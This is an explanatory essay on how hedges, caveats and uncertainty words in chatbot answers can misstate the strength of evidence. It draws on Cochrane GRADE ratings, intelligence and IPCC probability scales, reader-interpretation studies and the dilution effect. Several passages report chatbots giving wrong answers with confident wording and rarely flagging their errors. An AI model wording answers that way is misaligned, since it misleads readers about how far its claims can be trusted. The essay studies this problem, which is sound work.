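# Caveats and hedges that misrepresent the weight of evidence in language model answers

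## What a caveat reports and how it can mislead

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often qualify what they write. They may say that a treatment "may" help, that research is ongoing, that some experts disagree, or that the reader should see a doctor. Such wording is useful when it shows the reader how well supported a claim is. It misleads when it makes strong evidence look doubtful or weak evidence look settled. It also misleads when it appears as often with strong evidence as with weak, because the reader then learns nothing from it. Leaving out a qualification that is needed can do as much harm as adding one that isn't.

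Qualifications come in several forms. The claim that exercise prevents falls in older people can illustrate four of them:

- A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "I think": "Exercise may prevent falls."
- A caveat is a clause or sentence that states a limit, condition or doubt about a claim: "Most of the people in the trials were women."
- A disclaimer is a standard warning about the answer or its source: "This is not medical advice."
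- A balancing clause sets an opposing view beside a claim: "although some physiotherapists doubt that exercise is enough."

A reader could check the caveat about women against the trials, but the disclaimer would fit any medical answer, including a wrong one.

### What "uncertain" can mean

When a model calls a claim uncertain, the caveat could refer to the probability that the claim is true, the amount and quality of the evidence, or the chance that the model itself has made a mistake. These can easily differ. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is one half, and the evidence for that number is excellent. A local archive may establish beyond doubt who won a village chess tournament in 1954, while a model that wasn't trained on that record can only guess. An accurate caveat would then be about the model, such as "I have no record of this", whereas "historians are unsure" would be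 false.

Chatbots have often failed to signal their own mistakes. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several of them to identify news articles from snippets. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that test ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged only 7.5% of its responses. The paper also describes how researchers commonly divide a model's uncertainty into data uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or randomness that nobody can resolve, and model uncertainty, which more training data can usually reduce. Neither measures how much evidence exists for a claim. More training data might settle a question for the model without adding to the evidence that exists.

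### Weight of evidence in Keynes and Good

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, depending on which side it favours, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he did not know how important the idea was, and he thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) traces the distinction into his later *General Theory*, where he says in a footnote that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable".

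The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, used the phrase for something else. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight that evidence E gives to a hypothesis H as

W(H:E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

The ratio in brackets, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the evidence is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false. When H and its rival each fix the probability of every possible outcome, the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio. Taking the logarithm makes weights additive, so the initial log-odds of H plus the weight of the evidence equal the final log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Turing measured weight in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

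His example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3.01 decibans in favour of loading. Any other face is only four fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 0.97. If 41 throws bring 10 sixes, the sixes add about 30 decibans and the other 31 throws subtract about 30. Good's weight is then almost exactly zero, although Keynes's weight has grown with every throw. Someone who has seen no throws and someone who has seen all 41 would give practically the same odds, and both could call the matter uncertain.

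Here, weight of evidence means how strongly the available evidence, taken together, supports a claim. This is closer to Good's sense, in which evidence can weigh for or against a claim, but any practical grading of evidence also has to consider how much evidence there is, which is what Keynes meant by weight.

### Two claims from Cochrane reviews

Medicine has such a grading. Cochrane, a charity, publishes systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by a stated method, and its reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts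 at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistent results
- indirectness, meaning that the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in question
- imprecision
- publication bias, where some results never reach print

Each reason usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very severe problem can lower it by two. A large effect, or one that grows with the dose, can raise the rating of observational evidence. The rating is still a judgement, but the reviewers have to record their reasons.

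The Cochrane training slides *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) and the Japanese clinical guideline *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2* define the four levels in similar terms. Cochrane's 2019 review *Exercise for preventing falls in older people living in the community* uses all four.

| Certainty | Meaning | Wording in the falls review |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | Balance and functional exercises "reduce" the rate of falls (by 24%) |
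| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | Programmes that mix types of exercise "probably reduce" it (by 34%) |
| Low | The true effect may be very different from the estimate | Tai Chi "may reduce" it (by 19%) |
| Very low | Almost no confidence in the estimate | The effect on falls that lead to hospital admission "is unclear" |

The verbs reflect the certainty of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so the 34% reduction is hedged even though it is larger than the unhedged 24% reduction. The estimated reduction in hospital admissions is 22%, almost the same as the 23% reduction in the overall rate of falls. But the admissions estimate comes from two studies and is compatible with anything from a halving to an 18% increase, while the falls estimate comes from 59 studies and has a range of 17% to 29%.

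The high-certainty example is the overall finding that exercise reduces the rate of falls in older people living in the community. It comes from 59 studies with 12,981 participants. If 1,000 people would have 850 falls in a year without exercise, exercise would prevent about 195 of those falls.

The example rated very low is the claim that medical cannabis improves quality of life in people with insomnia. Cochrane's October 2026 news item, *Insufficient evidence to back medical cannabis for insomnia*, summarises a review of nine studies with 537 adults. Quality of life improved somewhat, but the pooled results were consistent with anything from a slight worsening to a large improvement. The reviewers downgraded the evidence largely because of bias in the studies, conflicting results and small samples. The lead author, Lucia Varela, said, "This does not mean that medical cannabis is ineffective."

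When certainty is very low, the verb can convey little about the evidence. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Medical Cannabis for the Treatment of Insomnia* (Varela, Miño Zambrano and colleagues), reported a preliminary estimate for quality of life of 0.84 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.61 to 2.29, and concluded that cannabis "may have little to no effect". The news item reported that cannabis "somewhat improved" quality of life. The analysis may have changed in between, but with an interval that wide, either phrase would mislead a reader who did not also see the words "very low certainty".

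Now put the same hedge on both claims:

> Exercise may reduce falls in older people.
>
> Medical cannabis may improve quality of life in people with insomnia.

Nobody could tell from these sentences which claim has 59 studies behind it. In Cochrane's usage "may" marks low certainty, so it understates the evidence on exercise by two levels and overstates the evidence on cannabis by one. Wording that fits the ratings looks like this:

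Exercise reduces falls in older people living in the community by about a quarter. It is unclear whether medical cannabis improves quality of life in people with insomnia, because the trial results fit anything from a slight worsening to a large improvement.

### Hedges that add precision

Hedging less everywhere would not solve the problem. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, an account of research writing, the linguist Hyland (2005) points out that scientists often write "X may cause Y" because it describes the state of knowledge more exactly than "X causes Y". The hedge separates what they have observed from what they infer. In 26 articles on cell and molecular biology, Hyland found that more than one word in every 50 was a hedge.

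According to Hyland, writers hedge not only to be precise but also to protect their reputations in case a claim turns out wrong, and to show deference to readers who have yet to accept it. One hedge can serve several of these purposes at once, and Hyland thinks it is often impossible to tell which the writer intended. Readers learn nothing about the evidence from a "may" that is there mainly for politeness.

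How often writers hedge also depends on the kind of text. Hyland counted 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words in philosophy articles and 9.6 in physics articles. He also found almost three times as many in research articles as in university textbooks on the same subjects. Part of the textbook gap reflects evidence, since textbooks mostly present claims that a field has accepted. The gap between disciplines depends more on what writers and readers can take for granted. A language model learns from all of this writing, so it can pick up a genre's hedging habits along with the link between hedges and evidence.

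Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, turns Hyland's point into a rule for editors. Words such as "may" or "is associated with" can define a claim, so an editor who cuts one to save space may change the argument. Rudkin tests a sentence by asking "what exact evidence licences this wording?" The framework is conceptual, and Rudkin does not claim that it improves papers, but the question works equally well on a sentence with no hedges and one with three.

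### From the evidence to the reader's belief

A claim in a model's answer passes through four stages: the evidence, the model's assessment of it, the wording, and what the reader ends up believing. Reference support is the strength of the evidence as graded by experts or a systematic review. Expressed certainty is how certain the text sounds, whether or not the claim is true. Reader-inferred support is how strong the reader believes the evidence for the claim is after reading the answer.

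A model can misjudge the evidence before it writes a caveat. It may have learned about cannabis and sleep from many enthusiastic news stories but not from the Cochrane review, or it may treat one small positive trial from a search as the whole literature. A carefully worded caveat will then accurately convey the model's mistaken assessment.

A model can assess the evidence correctly and still choose words that do not match it. It may add an ungrounded qualification, which is a doubt or restriction that the material it was given does not support. When it summarises or rewrites a text, it may introduce a certainty distortion, which is a change in expressed certainty that should have stayed the same. It may also create false balance by presenting two sides as closer in support than they are. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that the use of strengthening and weakening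 words ranged from matching the correctness of the answers perfectly to correlating negatively with it, so that more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers. The topic and the conversational context also affected the wording. Comparing wording with correctness cannot distinguish a bad assessment from a badly chosen word, because both appear as confident wording on a wrong answer.

Finally, a caveat can mislead because of how the reader interprets it. Different people assign very different probabilities to the same uncertainty word. They may also mistake a hedge for politeness, since people do hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status. People can often guess why a human adviser hedged, but a chatbot's user has only the response to go on.

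Errors at different steps can add up or cancel out. A model that overrates the evidence for cannabis and then adds a routine hedge may leave the reader with roughly the right impression by accident. The most important comparison is therefore between reference support and reader-inferred support.

### Why a true and well-calibrated answer can still mislead

Nearly any sentence built on "may" is true, including "Exercise may reduce falls", so truth is too weak a standard for judging a hedge. A common stricter standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are correct. If a calibrated model attaches 45% confidence to each of a large set of answers, about 45% of them are right.

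Calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, so a calibrated model can still hide differences between them. Imagine 100 health claims, 50 with strong evidence, of which 48 are true, and 50 with weak evidence, of which 22 are true. A model that gives every claim a 70% probability is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 are true. But it would tell readers that exercise is as likely to prevent falls as cannabis is to treat insomnia, although the evidence for exercise is stronger. Even accurate probabilities for each claim would leave out how much evidence there is. "50%" can describe a question that dozens of good trials have left evenly balanced or one that hardly anybody has studied.

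A true caveat can also mislead by repeating a weakness that the graders have already counted. Most trials in the falls review had an unclear or high risk of bias, mainly because participants and staff knew who was exercising. The Cochrane reviewers took this into account and still rated the evidence on falls as high certainty. If an answer adds that "most of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias" but leaves out the rating, a reader will probably trust the finding less than the reviewers did.

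### How preference training works

How a model hedges comes partly from preference training, which follows its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, usually so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. The language model then answers new questions, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. An LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts, can replace the human raters, and developers also use such judges to test finished models. These steps check an answer's wording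 against the evidence only if the rater does. If raters favour a confident or cautious tone, the model learns to use it whether or not the evidence warrants it.

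## How readers interpret words for uncertainty

In March 1951 a board of senior American intelligence analysts advised the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds they had meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls putting the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

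Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a scale. They began by giving each of 11 phrases a number, but the evidence was rarely good enough to separate 11 grades, and readers would not have noticed the differences. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five grades, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They left "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use it, or a synonym such as "may" or "might", when an event was neither certain nor impossible and they had no basis for giving odds. Kent warned that the word would stop alerting readers if analysts used it for trivial matters.

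Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scale gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word, and Kent admitted this. He gave up on printing the scale at the back of every estimate. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

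### Official scales

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is better known as ICD 203. Analysts must give both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, which depends on such things as the quantity and quality of their sources. They may not put the two in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because a hurried reader could think "high confidence" describes the odds of an attack.

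According to National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how intelligence products express uncertainty.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also keeps likelihood and confidence apart. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) with how far it agrees (low, medium or high). Readers are not supposed to turn it into a probability. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high,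 so "very likely" in an IPCC report implies good evidence as well as a high probability. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

The three scales give similar words different ranges:

| Wording | Kent (1964) | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 87–99% ("highly likely") | 80–95% | 90–100% |
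| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" for an American intelligence analyst but only "likely" for an IPCC author.

Cochrane's medical reviewers use "probably" and "may" to grade the evidence, not to give a percentage. "Exercise probably reduces falls" describes how far the reviewers trust an estimate, whereas "the attack will probably happen" under ICD 203 means a 55–80% chance. Kent's "may" gives neither odds nor a grade of evidence. When a language model writes "probably", a reader can't tell from the word alone which convention it has followed.

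Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that organisations' dictionaries of uncertainty vary greatly, and that researchers have tested only a few of them with readers.

### How the public reads the IPCC's terms

The IPCC's scale is one of the exceptions. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a numerical range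 beside every term. One was shown the IPCC's own range, and the other a narrower range within it.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When readers saw the words without numbers, the median reader was off by only a few percentage points on "very likely" but gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely". Individual readers also differed widely. For example, a quarter of the volunteers chose a probability below 70% when they read that the late 20th century was "very likely" the warmest 50-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 500 years. The researchers doubted that the IPCC meant a probability that low. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change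 did not consistently explain the differences between readers.

The test sentences may explain some of the trouble with "unlikely" and "very unlikely". To have enough examples, the researchers had reworded some of the sentences, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* (2011) and found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse.

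The table of definitions helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers' ranges for the four main terms that lay fully inside the IPCC's limits from 6% to 14%. This suggests that Kent's glossary at the back of every estimate would not have achieved much. Printing numbers in the sentence itself worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%, but 50% of volunteers still put some of the terms in the wrong order, down from 64%.

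A much larger 2014 study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses to eight sentences. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's mean estimate for "very unlikely" as 41%, although the IPCC defines it as less than 10%. Adding numbers beside the words again brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and made them more similar across languages.

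Any scale with fixed ends would produce part of this pull towards 50%. If the right answer is 95%, a careless reader can overshoot by at most five points but can undershoot by up to 95, so mistakes drag the average towards the middle. Medians are less sensitive to this, which is one reason the median for "very likely" in the 2009 study was so close to the definition. Whatever the cause, readers on average come away with less certainty than the word was supposed to convey.

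Budescu's other remedy was to change the definitions. He and his colleagues asked people what the words meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to set new boundaries. About 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations fell within the right range under these boundaries, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. The change moves the definition of "very likely" closer to how readers already interpret it, so a writer who means 97% has to give the number. It doesn't help readers understand sentences already in print. Budescu recommends printing a range every time, and a narrower one where the evidence allows.

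### "Rare" side effects

In medicine, the gap between a word's definition and how readers interpret it can be far larger. The European Commission's guidance for drug labels, as summarised by Vanderbilt Health, defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects up to 1 person in 1,000, and a "common" one as affecting up to 1 in 10. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words or whether they prefer numbers. Average interpretations ranged across studies from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". The pooled average for "rare" was about 10%. If 10,000 people take a drug, at most 10 should get a rare side effect by the official definition, but the average reader would expect about 1,000.

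The true gap may be smaller, because people's answers depend on how researchers ask. One study in the review offered women a choice of risks between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". People who have to name a percentage may not think of fractions of 1%. The same patients might therefore treat a "rare" side effect as negligible in one setting and alarming in another. In 10 of the 12 samples where researchers asked about preferences, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

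### Phrases that point in opposite directions

Participants in these experiments gave numbers, but two phrases can stand for the same number and still lead a reader to different conclusions. Suppose a treatment helps one patient in five. A doctor could say "there is a small chance that it will help" or "it is doubtful that it will help". Both are fair descriptions of 20%, and Kent's list puts "doubtful" in a band that starts there. The phrase "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that the treatment works, and the patient may decide to try it, while "doubtful" draws attention to the possibility that it fails.

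The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. Adding "because" to each sentence shows the difference. "There is a small chance that it will help, because…" is naturally followed by a reason the treatment might work, such as a plausible mechanism. "It is doubtful that it will help, because…" is naturally followed by a reason it might not, such as disappointing trials.

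Hedges and caveats also point readers towards or away from a claim. "Exercise may reduce falls" emphasises the possibility that it does, while "it is uncertain whether exercise reduces falls" emphasises the possibility that it doesn't, even if the writer has the same evidence in mind. Changing one into the other can alter the advice a reader takes from an answer without making any statement in it false. A test that asks readers only for a percentage could miss this, so it is worth also asking what they would do or recommend. In related advice, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors consider reporting both the chance that an outcome will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

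### Comparing models with people

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots about ten terms for probability, such as "rare". They wrote the questions as a patient might, and varied how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded. In March 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The odds of an answer without a number were more than four times as high when the patient sounded anxious, and more than three times as high when the condition was serious.

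The researchers then instructed the models to give a single probability every time. For the "likely" family the models came very close to the human averages in the earlier review:

- "very likely": 82% for the models, 84% for people
- "likely": 69% and 72%
- "probable": 70% for both

The models did less well with words for frequency. Their average for "rare" was 4%, which is below the public's 10% but still at least 40 times the drug-label definition. For "common" it was 36%, ranging from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini. Jackson and colleagues conclude that models are closer to lay readers than to the official guidance. That is true of most of the terms, but for "common" both Claude and Grok were nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the public's 59%. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the models' estimates also changed significantly with the patient's tone or the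 seriousness of the condition, although a drug-label definition should depend on neither.

Models can also judge how confident a whole sentence sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write thousands of hedged answers and paid people to rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. GPT-5's ratings typically differed from the human averages by about 13.5 points, while those of a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human ratings differed by about 7. Both figures probably make human readers look more predictable than they are. The team kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings it collected, mostly by discarding those far from the average for each confidence level, which removes careless answers but also ratings from people who read the sentence differently.

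A model may define a phrase sensibly but use it in a different sense. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked models to answer questions using phrases from a list of uncertainty terms. They calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o's "very likely" on science questions, it was 36%. People interpret the phrase as 85% on average, and ChatGPT-4o put it at 77% when Jackson and colleagues asked.

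The exact figure of 36% is shaky. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" received the same value, and "likely" came out at exactly zero, which suggests the method had few examples of some phrases to learn from. A simpler result from the same study is more convincing. The researchers gave each phrase its average human meaning and checked whether GPT-4o's correct answers sounded more confident than its wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the phrases scored 0.41, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They beat chance in the other seven combinations of model and question set, so the phrases usually carry some information, but a reader can't tell when they don't.

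A model may also have to put someone else's numbers into words, for example when it explains a weather forecast or a medical risk score. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 sampled probabilities. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven others for how certain the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But they often used the phrases out of order, for instance by calling one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They were considerably worse at describing the certainty of the forecast than the likelihood of the event. Giving them the summary statistics, so that they did not have to calculate them, did not solve the problem.

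In that experiment, the certainty of a forecast depended on a hypothetical sample size, which is close to what Keynes meant by weight. The result therefore suggests that models are worse at describing how much evidence there is than which way it points. There are two reasons for caution. Six of the nine models were small open ones, although GPT-5.4 was also tested. The scoring also penalised models for leaving any of the phrases unused, including "completely uncertain", which a sensible model would have avoided because even the vaguest forecasts were fairly precise. For an event with a chance near 50%, almost all the samples lay within about 14 percentage points of that figure.

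Readers' interpretations also vary with the language of the answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Between seven and ten native speakers of each language then judged how likely the model seemed to think its answer was correct. Italian and Hindi readers rated the weakest expressions of confidence higher than other readers did, while Japanese readers rated the strongest lower. Averaged over all levels, the readers' ranges ran from 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese.

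The study can't show that Italians trust hedges more than other readers do. The model wrote the hedges separately in each language, so its weakest Italian phrases may be stronger than its weakest English ones. At the next level up, the English and German hedges received higher values than the Italian and Hindi ones, which doesn't fit a general Italian tendency to trust hedges more. With so few readers per language, one or two unusual people could also shift an average. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks for "low confidence" in seven languages will get hedges that don't give readers the same impression in all of them.

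### "Very likely" from writer to reader

Suppose a writer believes a claim has a 95% chance of being true and uses the IPCC's scale to describe it as "very likely", which means a 90–100% chance. A reader who knows the scale loses only a little precision.

Most people don't know it. In the 2009 experiment, the median reading was 86% when the sentence contained no numbers. That implies a 14% chance that the claim is false, almost three times the 5% the writer meant. The typical volunteer also thought the phrase could cover a span of 26 percentage points. A quarter of all the volunteers put it below 70%, which makes the chance that the claim is false at least six times what the writer meant. A reader who asks a chatbot for help may get no number, or one anywhere from 77% to 90%, the range the four models gave.

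Writers can also print the range next to the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)". In the experiment, this raised the median reading to 90% and narrowed the typical span to 16 points. Printing a range only five points wide narrowed the span to 11 points.

The range still leaves out how good the evidence is, which ICD 203 would have the writer put in a separate sentence.

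## Caveats that appear whatever the evidence

Even a reader who understands a caveat perfectly learns nothing about the evidence from it if the writer adds it to strong and weak claims alike. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a series of health claims, half with strong evidence and half with weak evidence. Before they read an answer, the odds that its claim has weak evidence are 1 to 1. If the chatbot adds "more research is needed" equally often to both kinds of claim, the odds are still 1 to 1 after they read the caveat.

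A careful writer might add that caveat to 90% of the weak claims and 10% of the strong ones. Out of 100 weak and 100 strong claims, 90 weak ones and 10 strong ones would then carry it, so the odds that a claim with the caveat is weak are 9 to 1. This is Good's rule with odds instead of log-odds:

odds of weak evidence after the caveat = odds before × P(caveat | weak) / P(caveat | strong)

Here the fraction, a likelihood ratio, is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, or about 9.5 decibans. If the caveat is missing, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, and the odds are 9 to 1 that the evidence is strong.

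If a model adds the caveat to 90% of both kinds of claim, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same whether or not the caveat appears.

| Weak claims with the caveat | Strong claims with the caveat | Odds of weak evidence if the caveat is there | Odds of weak evidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

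The writer in the last row rarely uses the caveat but is as selective as the first, so the caveat is equally informative when it appears. But readers learn almost nothing from its absence, because most of the weak claims don't have it either.

These odds are right only for a reader who knows how the model uses caveats. A reader who wrongly assumes that the indiscriminate model is selective will conclude that the evidence is probably weak for nine out of ten of the strong claims. A reader who has noticed the habit will skip the caveats, and will probably keep skipping them when the model has a good reason to include one.

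Indiscriminate caveats also make careful ones less useful. If a person gets half their answers from the careful writer and half from the indiscriminate model, they see the caveat on 90% of the weak claims and 50% of the strong ones. If they can't tell which answers came from which source, the caveat's likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.8.

### Relevance and politeness

In conversation, people normally assume that a speaker adds a caveat only when they have a particular reason to. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being relevant and saying no more than they need to. If a friend recommends a restaurant and adds that nobody got food poisoning there last week, you will wonder why they mentioned it. Similarly, "more research is needed" is true of almost any medical finding, but a reader who sees it after "exercise reduces falls"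 may reasonably think the writer had a particular doubt in mind.

A reader can also take a hedge as a sign of tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness, in varying order. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each one, participants judged how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news gently.

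For deafness, 60% thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. Those who thought so also took the word to mean a higher probability:

| | Doctor was unsure | Doctor was tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% |

The participants chose their own explanation of the doctor's wording, so the experiment can't prove that reading it as tact caused the higher estimates. But the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times gave almost the same probability for deafness as for insomnia, as expected if tact explains the difference. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes later experiments in which listeners who thought a speaker was polite or cautious again raised their estimates of bad outcomes.

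Readers can interpret a routine hedge in opposite ways. If a chatbot writes that a symptom is "possibly" a sign of something serious, one person may take the word as doubt and relax, while another may think the chatbot is softening bad news.

### How minor points dilute important ones

Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of strong evidence, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley demonstrated it in 1981, and Zukier followed it up a year later. In one of their examples, people predicted very different grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

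Researchers disagree about why the dilution effect happens. One explanation is that people average the pieces of information they receive instead of adding them up, so a worthless piece pulls the average down. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless draw on Grice to argue that people use irrelevant details partly because they assume nobody would have mentioned them otherwise. A reply, *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best for this conversational explanation. A new experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis didn't support it either.

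*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* offers a third account. Its participants judged likelihood ratios for simple visual stimuli, so the researchers could check their answers against the correct ones. They were accurate when they saw useful and useless evidence together, but they overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone. If that is also true of written answers, some of the apparent harm from an irrelevant caveat may be a correction of overconfidence. A drop in readers' confidence doesn't by itself show that they have become less accurate.

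The effect also occurs with warnings that are relevant but minor. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full advertisement, and half heard a version that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe overall.

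They remembered more of the major side effects (3.18 on average, against 2.78), so they hadn't stopped listening. Printed advertisements and a one-page fact sheet about other drugs produced the same result. Across the studies, the difference was 0.285 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

Adding mild side effects to a list of serious ones doesn't make a drug safer. The ratings could still be defended, because mild side effects lower the average severity of the list, and "how severe are the side effects?" could be a question about the average. But in one experiment, Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked how safe the drug would be to take, and the difference remained. The longer list affected how attractive people found the drugs only indirectly, through the lower severity ratings.

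In the final experiment, the researchers tested a remedy by printing the major side effects in large, bold, red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. People then rated the full list just as severe as the major side effects alone.

Applying this to model answers requires an analogy between side effects and caveats. An answer about a herbal remedy might warn that it can stop a contraceptive pill from working, then add that results vary, that supplements can upset the stomach and that more research would help. All four statements may be true, but the last three could make the first seem less serious, even to somebody who reads and remembers it.

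### What readers infer from a missing caveat

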